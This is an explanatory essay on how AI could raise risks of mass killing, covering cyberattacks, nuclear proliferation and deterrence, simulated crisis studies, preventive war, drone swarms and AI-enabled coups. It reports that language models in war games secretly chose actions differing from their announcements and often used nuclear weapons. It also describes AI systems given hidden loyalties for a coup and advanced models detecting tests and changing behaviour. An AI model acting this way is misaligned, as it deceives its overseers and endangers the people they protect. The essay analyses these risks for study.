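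A cyberattack that killed many thousands would therefore have to do much more than break into a network. It might cut off power or water across a large region for weeks, which would mean damaging equipment that is hard to replace and preventing operators from running the system by hand. Or it might make an industrial site release poison into the surrounding area. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, was an accident, but it showed that such a site can hold enough poison to kill thousands. The attacker would have to understand the particular plant and defeat the safety equipment designed to shut it down. In 2017 hackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia but apparently made a mistake, and the plant shut down safely.

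AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested had failed all ten. A simulation leaves out much of what protects a real site, including mechanical safety valves and staff who notice something is wrong. But the result is a reason not to assume that attacks on machinery will stay as rare as they have been.

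Hacking has also killed few people partly because hackers have had other aims. Neither criminals seeking ransoms nor spies seeking secrets gain from killing thousands of people. A government that did so by hacking would risk the same retaliation as if it had used missiles. Governments at war have used hacking mainly to support other weapons. In February 2026 the United States and Israel reportedly disrupted Iran's command and sensor networks before their airstrikes, and the deaths came from the bombs. The absence of mass-casualty cyberattacks is therefore only partly evidence that they are difficult, because the people most able to carry one out have had little reason to try.

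### What carries over to other weapons

The hacking record supports part of the access argument. AI went from helping a state-backed team in September 2025 to attacking more than a thousand websites for one person a year later. The speed of that change is a reason to be cautious about assuming that skill will remain a barrier in other fields.

But hacking suits AI unusually well. A hacker learns within seconds whether an exploit works, and a failed attempt costs a few dollars. When Claude invented passwords, its users could discover the error by trying them. Someone growing bacteria may wait days for a result, may not know what went wrong, and can fall ill from a mistake. In the same year as the espionage campaign, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found little measurable benefit from AI, although the two cases involved different models and different measures. The lesson from hacking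 applies most directly to the parts of a weapons project done on a computer, such as designing a DNA sequence.

Hacking helps least with building nuclear weapons. A hacker might steal a bomb design, but three young physicists largely worked one out themselves in the 1960s, and hacking can't supply plutonium. Stolen money can help a state that already has reactors and weapons factories. Binance's rivals helped freeze about $2.5 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to Roberts, which left the thieves with about $3.8 billion. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official quoted by Greig, says North Korea spends such money on its weapons of mass destruction.

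## Does AI make nuclear weapons more likely to spread or be used?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The latest, North Korea, first tested one in 2006. Each new nuclear state is another government that might use them. AI could raise the risk of nuclear use by helping more states get these weapons, or by making the states that already have them more willing to use them.

### Why so few states have the bomb

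The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, not learning a secret. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, so a state has to enrich it, usually with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it from radioactive spent fuel. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew that no single secret, however well kept, could stop other countries. The Nth Country Experiment later supported that view.

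The plants that do this work are expensive and hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that they give off detectable emissions or need large buildings, whereas the final assembly of a weapon needs only a small laboratory. Inspectors and spies therefore concentrate on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks declared sites with visits, seals and cameras, and governments add satellite images and intercepted communications. This system largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq until 1991, but early detection gives other countries time to respond with sanctions or force, as Israel did when it destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007.

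### What AI could do for a state near the threshold

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. AI could help such a country by doing some of the work of scarce specialists, improving the design of an enrichment plant, and replacing some physical tests with simulations. Advanced manufacturing tools might let it make parts at home that it would otherwise have to import. A programme with fewer recruits, purchases and tests leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. If the country already has a stock of suitable fissile material, AI might also shorten the final step of making it into a weapon, which is the hardest step for outsiders to detect.

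A terrorist group would gain very little from any of this. A better centrifuge design is useless to people who can't build a large plant and protect it for years. Panda notes that states have always had a monopoly on the nuclear material in weapons programmes, so a group would first have to steal or buy some.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, doubts that AI will change much even for states. In the same Federation of American Scientists report, Long argues that AI needs data from real weapons tests to speed up warhead design. Most of these data belong to old nuclear powers, above all the United States, so AI would mainly improve the strongest arsenals. Long thinks China may be an exception, since it has money and computers but has tested far less. The argument is more convincing for advanced warheads than for a first, crude bomb, since the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb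 without testing its design. But a country with a good design would still need the fissile material.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and those that help others detect it. AI improves both. It can sort through satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden programme, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. But companies constantly improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, while governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

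In the mathematical model, hiding starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. Detection gains five points in the third year and four in the seventh, while hiding rises along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120. The chance that others discover a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores. It is about 50% when the scores are equal and never falls below 10%, however good hiding becomes. States in the model make an average of one secret attempt worldwide every 20 years.

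Allison and Herzog then vary how fast hiding improves. They also run a version in which states become up to four times as likely to try once hiding is clearly ahead of detection, and another that adds three large, early investments in detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Early growth of hiding technology | Attempts stay constant | Attempts rise as hiding gets easier | Attempts can rise, but detection improves greatly |
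|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The 33% is close to the highest figure the assumptions allow. If the chance of detection stayed at its 10% minimum for the whole decade, there would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45 undetected attempts on average, which gives a 36% chance of at least one. The jump to 76% therefore comes almost entirely from assuming that more governments would try, which is a claim about politics. Allison and Herzog concede that they had no precedent for the relevant numbers and chose them for plausibility.

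The seven-month doubling time is also a weak point. It describes progress in AI, but a hidden enrichment plant still needs buildings, equipment and uranium. Allison and Herzog represent these physical limits with the ceiling of 120, but even their greatly improved detection reaches only 82, so in the fastest scenario the limits never allow detection to regain its lead. They present the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast, and an undetected attempt does not necessarily produce a bomb. Their most useful result is that early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk when AI improves slowly but reduces it much less when AI improves very fast.

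### Choosing to use the bomb

Nuclear weapons are misused only if someone chooses to use them first. A leader who fires first to win a war, or to destroy an enemy's missiles before they can launch, makes that choice. A launch caused by faulty equipment is an accident. Retaliation for an attack that isn't happening also counts as an accident for this purpose, because the leader who orders it believes the other side has already started a nuclear war.

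CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, finds that AI could create nuclear risks through command systems, the balance between nuclear forces, and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones. The size of these risks depends on which tasks people still do, whether everything relies on one AI system, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The balance between nuclear forces matters most for deliberate use, because deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

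Missile submarines usually guarantee that capability, because they are small and hard to find in vast oceans. Lin (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an adversary who could find them by combining AI with advanced sensors might be more tempted to try a disarming first strike. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Rehman (2025) describes the faint signals that a very advanced AI might use, such as wakes and tiny changes in water temperature. Such an AI might also track the missiles that some countries move by road or rail.

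### How many warheads would survive?

If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, an average of 200 × (1 − p) survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

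The prospect of two survivors might well deter a leader. Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many of today's are far more powerful. The leader also can't be sure that the true figure is 99%. By the rule of three, an attacker would need about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and nobody can hold such trials against another country's real submarines. But missile defences could stop some of the survivors. If they had an 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance that no warhead got through would rise from 13% to 67%.

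Deterrence is weaker when a leader already expects to be attacked, which is why better detection is more dangerous in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose the enemy has 200 warheads. If the enemy fires first, all 200 may arrive. If the leader strikes first and destroys each warhead with 99% probability, two survive on average. Judged only by the expected number of incoming warheads, striking first is better if the leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 1%. If each warhead is destroyed with 95% probability, the threshold is 5%. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including all the people the first strike would kill.

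The weaker side can make the same calculation, and the Federation of American Scientists reports a concern that it would feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. It could also build more, but if an attack were expected to destroy 99% of its warheads, it would need 1,000 for about ten to survive.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If the 200 warheads are on four submarines, 50 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still ten. But the chance that none survives rises from about 1 in 28,500 to 81%. If any submarine survives, at least 50 warheads remain.

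A shared cause could also make the submarines survive or be destroyed together. A new kind of sensor might expose them all, or an error in the attacker's software might save them all. In the extreme case, the attacker's system works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely otherwise. The average number of survivors is still two, but the actual number would be either zero or 200. A cautious leader might find a 1% chance of total retaliation unacceptable, but a desperate one might take the risk.

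AI also helps the side that is hiding. Rehman expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding and finding, with underwater drones that imitate submarines and false images that confuse an enemy's sensors. Any lead might be brief and hard to recognise, and this uncertainty could discourage a first strike but also drive an arms race. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that no country could use AI to dominate the world completely while its rivals kept a secure second strike. If they are right, second-strike capability limits the power a country can gain from AI, but overcoming it also becomes one of the most valuable goals for an ambitious government.

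### When a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

A nuclear war may be more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin without one. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming, even though nobody had connected AI to a nuclear weapon.

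The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly armies can now find and strike targets. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that American forces used AI to help hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. American drones hunted for hidden missiles while Iranian crews tried to fire them first. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed country losing launchers at this rate might fear for its nuclear missiles too, and its leader might decide to use some before losing them.

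This could plausibly happen on the Korean peninsula. Rehman notes that South Korea plans to use conventional weapons against the North's forces and asks how better AI tracking would affect a crisis there. In 2022 North Korea stated that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Better conventional targeting might therefore provoke the strike that South Korea wants to prevent. North Korea may have exaggerated how automatic its response would be, since the threat is meant to deter.

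Speed also leaves less time to reconsider. AI Frontiers points to hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and so may escape detection until late in their flight. They could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials considered some of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' discussions similarly said that diplomacy is useful partly because it is slow.

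### Cyberattack and deception

An attacker who disabled a country's nuclear command system could make all its surviving warheads useless at once. The calculation above assumes independence, so it leaves out this kind of shared failure. AI has made ordinary hacking cheaper and faster, but break-ins at commercial websites are poor evidence that anyone could break into a nuclear command system. Even a suspected intrusion might be dangerous if it led a government to doubt that its weapons would work when needed.

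AI can also create false evidence. Rehman describes fake images inserted into a satellite feed and convincing imitations of people in the chain of command. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and spread AI-generated images online. A leader who fires in response to a fake attack does so by mistake, but whoever made the fake may have wanted a war, which would make it misuse.

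The same tools could help prevent an attack. Governments could use AI to repair flaws in their command systems. They could also use it to make decoy submarines harder to tell from real ones, which would give an enemy leader less reason to trust a plan to sink all the real ones.

### AI in warning and command

AI in warning systems mostly affects the risk of accidents. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that newer AI could improve how these systems process and verify information. Long expects AI to combine radar and infrared readings faster, and considers the added risk of a false alarm modest compared with the existing risk.

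Lin describes a false alarm that AI might have made worse. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a realistic Soviet attack. An AI system relying on the same sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the attack as real, because the tape supplied the same data a real attack would produce. A person had to look for evidence elsewhere. Long suggests also giving AI systems intelligence about the enemy's readiness, which might have revealed the inconsistency. AI is therefore likely to be better at correcting random sensor errors than at noticing that all its information comes from one false source. People also tend to trust a computer's conclusions too much, so a confident wrong answer could be worse than an uncertain one.

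AI Frontiers argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of modern weapons, but that fears of a machine starting one are misplaced. Leaders are unlikely to give up the most important decision they could ever make, especially authoritarian ones who dislike sharing power. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions.

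Leaders have delegated some control over nuclear launches before. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further orders from the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Russia reportedly still maintains it. Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not fully trust their generals. A modern dictator with the same problems might want an AI copy of his judgement to take over if he died. Such a system is meant for retaliation, so its main danger is an accidental launch. It could also reduce the temptation to kill the leader in a surprise attack.

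Human control does little to prevent misuse when the person in control wants to attack. AI could make a deliberate strike easier by quickly preparing new attack plans, or by replacing officers who might refuse an order, as one may have done on a Soviet submarine in 1962. It could also make a strike less likely by giving a worried leader better evidence that no attack is coming. The effect depends on which tasks governments automate, and they keep most of the details secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that the integration of AI into these systems has begun without the necessary safeguards.

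### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models act when they make nuclear decisions themselves. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

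Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These weapons are meant for military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

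*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The study gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalating a crisis, and had them choose from a fixed list of options. Varying the country each model advised and repeating every question five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

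The studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Jensen and colleagues report the share of single answers, whereas Payne reports the share of whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still well below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap may come from the study design, since Payne's models were competing to win and had to respond to an opponent that was also escalating.

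Neither result is a good estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's percentages rest on 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, and no people played the same games for comparison. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either, and their fixed lists of options left out moves such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. Newer models may also behave differently from the versions tested.

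The inconsistency of the answers matters more for misuse than the average rates. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again. Neither study tested whether such advice would change a leader's decision. To find out, researchers would have to put people in the leader's role, give only some of them a model's advice, and compare their decisions.

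## Does AI make governments more likely to attack rivals or their own people?

Most governments can already kill thousands of people. They have artillery and aircraft, some have nerve agents or nuclear weapons, and few need AI to tell them how to use these weapons. They hold back mostly because a rival might retaliate or their own soldiers and officials might refuse to take part. AI could weaken both restraints. It could also give a government a new reason to start a war if a rival seemed about to gain AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

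### Why a weakening state might attack first

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful bargain would always leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) builds on James Fearon's 1995 model to explain why states may still fight. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise its neighbour generous terms. But no court can enforce the promise, and the state will have good reason to break it once the neighbour can no longer resist. The neighbour foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

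A simple version has two periods, before and after the shift in power, with the first so short that only the long-run outcome matters. The states are dividing something worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it, minus a share c that the war destroys. The weakening state would win with probability q now and r later. If it fights now, it can expect q × (1 − c). If it waits, its rival will demand at least what the rival could expect from a later war, (1 − r) × (1 − c), so the weakening state can keep at most the remainder. Fighting now is better when

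(q − r) × (1 − c) > c

The left side reflects how much power the state is about to lose, and the right side is the cost of war.

A hypothetical country has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 5% chance once its rival has a decisive lead in AI. The table gives calculations for three cases, using invented numbers.

| Case | Value of fighting now | Most it can keep by waiting |
|---|---|---|
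| War destroys 20% of what is at stake | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| War destroys 90%, now or later | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| War destroys 90% now, but only 5% once the rival has decisive AI | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the first case the country attacks. In the second, which resembles nuclear war, it waits, and it can expect good terms because its rival would also gain almost nothing from fighting. The third case shows how decisive AI is different. The rival could later win at little cost to itself, for example by disarming the country before it could retaliate, so the country would lose nearly everything by waiting. Waiting is still better than a nuclear war, but by a margin small enough for a desperate leader to misjudge.

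The country also has to believe the shift is coming. In the first case, it gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 56%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things an American adversary might doubt: that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. An adversary that gave each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at 12.5%.

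Fearon now doubts the first of them. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a nuclear-armed state could still destroy some of an attacker's cities, if necessary by smuggling bombs past a perfect missile defence. In a war between such states, the side willing to run the greater nuclear risk can prevail even if it is weaker. Better AI would therefore do little to help one nuclear power conquer another. If so, q − r is small and the case for attacking early disappears. But a government acts on its beliefs about AI, and Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that kept them at peace.

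Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several more reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders would find the danger harder to dismiss if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such fears to turn an existing dispute into a war.

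*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. This is consistent with Powell's model, in which the attacker is the state whose advantage is temporary. A state with a monopoly is more likely to win now than after its rival catches up.

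A leading state could try to make its promises believable, and they would need to hold only until other states catch up. Patell and Guest consider public pledges, which work when the state or its leaders would suffer for breaking them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish a state only while they still have some power over it. The officials who made the pledge may also leave office, or change their minds when overwhelming power comes within reach. Patell and Guest also look for steps that would make an attack that threatens a rival's survival difficult or impossible, although some of these depend on technology that does not exist. They think credible restraint is hard if everyone is certain of American dominance, but more feasible if adversaries have realistic doubts about it.

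### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to seize lasting dominance with AI, at first by secretly disrupting the training of new AI systems and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

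Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while a saboteur must act before the dangerous system exists and so needs to know when it is about to appear. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that spies will often get this wrong. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and concluding that it is racing ahead.

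Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. If there were a 5% chance in a given year that a rival was close to a breakthrough, and spies detected 90% of real cases but also raised false alarms in 10% of harmless ones, about two alarms in three would be false. These figures are invented, but the problem remains unless false alarms are much rarer than real bids.

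A second difficulty is deciding what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose fully automated AI research as the trigger, meaning research in which AI systems design their successors without people. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold, since no country has tested how much damage to the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. That is true of an attack that everyone would recognise, but automated research is harder to recognise because it grows out of ordinary work. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the last people stopped contributing.

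The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less drastic, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that developers may learn to resist them. Missile strikes would then be the only remaining threat, and each side might feel it had to act quickly or not at all.

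Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers critics blame on the strategy come from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that an agreed series of small steps, with inspections, would give them something to try before resorting to war. This is a fair point about the source of the danger, but it does not show that early sabotage would reduce it, since a small step helps only if the victim believes it is small. They compare their proposal to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

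### Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

AI could also change how governments fight. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine two ways military AI might lead to a global catastrophe. One is through its links to nuclear weapons. The other is through swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The researchers call such swarms "concerning" and also ask what barriers and disincentives there are to using them for mass killing.

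The war in Ukraine shows how many people drones can kill. Ukraine made about two million of them in 2024, and Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that drones were causing around 70% of casualties on both sides. Over several years of fighting, that amounts to tens of thousands of deaths, well within the range of catastrophic misuse. But people flew most of these drones, and most of the dead were soldiers at the front. United Nations monitors confirmed that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians between February 2022 and April 2025.

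Autonomy could replace the pilots in such an attack. If one drone in ten killed someone, killing 10,000 people would take 100,000 drones. At $1,000 each, they would cost $100 million, which many governments could afford, and Ukraine made twenty times as many in a single year. Using them all at once with today's methods would take about as many pilots as drones, but software that could reliably find and strike people would eliminate the need for almost all of those pilots.

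Small drones also have a short range, so the attacker would have to fly them in on larger aircraft or bring thousands of truckloads close to the target. Ukraine did the latter on a small scale in June 2025, when it smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. Like a chemical weapon, a swarm kills only in proportion to its size. Defenders can jam the drones or shoot them down, and residents can stay indoors. A single nuclear missile avoids most of these problems, so a nuclear power has little reason to prefer a swarm for destroying a city.

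A drone swarm might still appeal to a government because, unlike a nuclear bomb, it leaves buildings standing and spreads no radiation. It could also, in principle, pick out men of fighting age or people whose faces are on a list. These features might make mass killing easier to hide or excuse, especially when the victims cannot retaliate. The Kurds of Halabja had no way to retaliate when Iraq attacked them with gas, and a government today could use drones for such an attack. The added risk is therefore greatest for people whose government cannot protect them or is itself the attacker.

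AI may help defending armies more than attacking ones. Fearon expects this because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find them. Hacking could also discourage attacks, since a general who suspects the enemy has hacked the army's computers can't rely on a complicated plan. Both arguments are informed guesses, and a temporary technological lead can favour the attacker. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had long disputed with Armenia.

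According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, several countries already use AI to help people make decisions on the battlefield. The foundation stresses the danger of miscalculation and unintended escalation, but a government that expects to win quickly with AI may also be more willing to start a war deliberately.

Software weapons avoid the problem of numbers. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that autonomous hacking programs could copy themselves across many networks and would therefore be harder to contain than any physical weapon. NotPetya spread in a similar way without AI, and much of the damage fell outside the country Russia meant to attack. A program that could also adapt to each new network might do more harm. The risk of uncontrolled spread may deter some governments, because their own economies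 use much of the same software.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally or kill opponents needs other people to do most of the work. In August 1991, elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but they did not stop its members from meeting and, within hours, voting to end martial law.

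In *AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check if it surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Today even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems and the machines they control could do those jobs, a ruler could make them loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone who helped build the systems could also hide such a loyalty in them, so that they seemed to obey the state until the coup. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

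Repression also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 citizens, and even more informers. A government that used AI to read messages and recognise faces could watch a whole population with a small fraction of that staff and identify organisers before a protest began. Surveillance kills nobody by itself, but it makes a later massacre easier by helping the government find victims and prevent resistance.

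Replacing human helpers with AI would matter more if those helpers often refused orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the army in under other officers, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed more than half a million. Governments have evidently found many willing killers. AI increases the danger most where a ruler cannot find enough of them, because the army is divided, the victims are popular or too few people share the ruler's hatred.

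One reply to Davidson and colleagues is that even a better-planned coup has to overcome courts, parliaments, the press and regional governments. Fearon makes a related point about war, where even a brilliant idea depends on factories and on organisations full of people who want different things. This reply is strong for the next few years, since no government has enough capable robots to patrol a capital city. It becomes weaker as machines take over more of the work people do now. A court's ruling has force only because people with weapons will carry it out, so a ruler whose forces are machines may be able to ignore it.

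Rival agencies also offer protection. Many governments divide armed force between an army, a police force and a separate guard, partly so that no single commander can take over. They could divide AI in the same way, by giving each agency a system from a different company. The protection would fail if one group had much better AI than all the others, or if every agency used the same supplier and someone had tampered with that supplier's systems.

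Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders, and a model might refuse more reliably than a conscript who fears for his family. But machines running the same model would not decide independently. If each of 20 army units independently had a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obeyed would be 0.08%. If one model controlled all 20 and had the same 30% chance of refusing, that chance would be 70%. The difference is smaller in practice, because real soldiers watch what other units do. A ruler who controls the training can also remove the refusals, which is much quicker than replacing an army.

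Testing may not reveal a hidden loyalty because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. The value of a model trained to refuse therefore depends on who can inspect it and who can alter it. A legislature with access to both the training records and the finished system would be much harder to deceive than one that had to rely on the president's word.

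### How AI could restrain governments

States sometimes fight because both expect to win, and AI could prevent some of these wars by giving leaders a more accurate picture of the enemy's forces. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI might also be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human judgement, and could help states monitor arms control agreements. But AI could also make war more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count missiles, so two governments with excellent intelligence about each other's tanks might still disagree about which of them is stronger.

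Verification helps less with the commitment problem than with misperception. An inspector can confirm that a rival is keeping its promise today but cannot stop it from breaking the promise once it is strong enough. Inspection does give early warning, and it slows the shift in power if both sides agree to limits. In Powell's model, a large shift leads to war when it is also rapid, because a slower one gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain. Mazarr expects the actual transition to be slow and uneven, with gains in some fields arriving years before others, so that neither country faces a single moment when it must fight or surrender. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little.

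The same information could restrain a government at home only if people outside the government had access to it. A legislature or a newspaper could use AI to search official records for illegal orders or missing money, but a ruler who controlled both the records and the AI could use it to find the officials most likely to refuse orders.

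## What would AI better than any human expert add?

In most of the cases so far, AI gave people knowledge or labour that an expert could already have supplied. A chatbot that coaches a beginner through a laboratory procedure spreads existing expertise, and so does an agent that breaks into websites with familiar techniques. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts. AI that outperformed every expert at research could also discover things that nobody knows.

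Spreading existing expertise can make an attacker at most as capable as the best specialists alive. In the worked example of a group trying to build a nuclear bomb, perfect design help raised the chance of success only fivefold, and the group still had just a 0.1% chance of getting fissile material. New knowledge could raise that chance. If someone discovered how to enrich uranium in a small workshop, the main barrier to nuclear terrorism would fall for everyone who learned the method.

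### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy.

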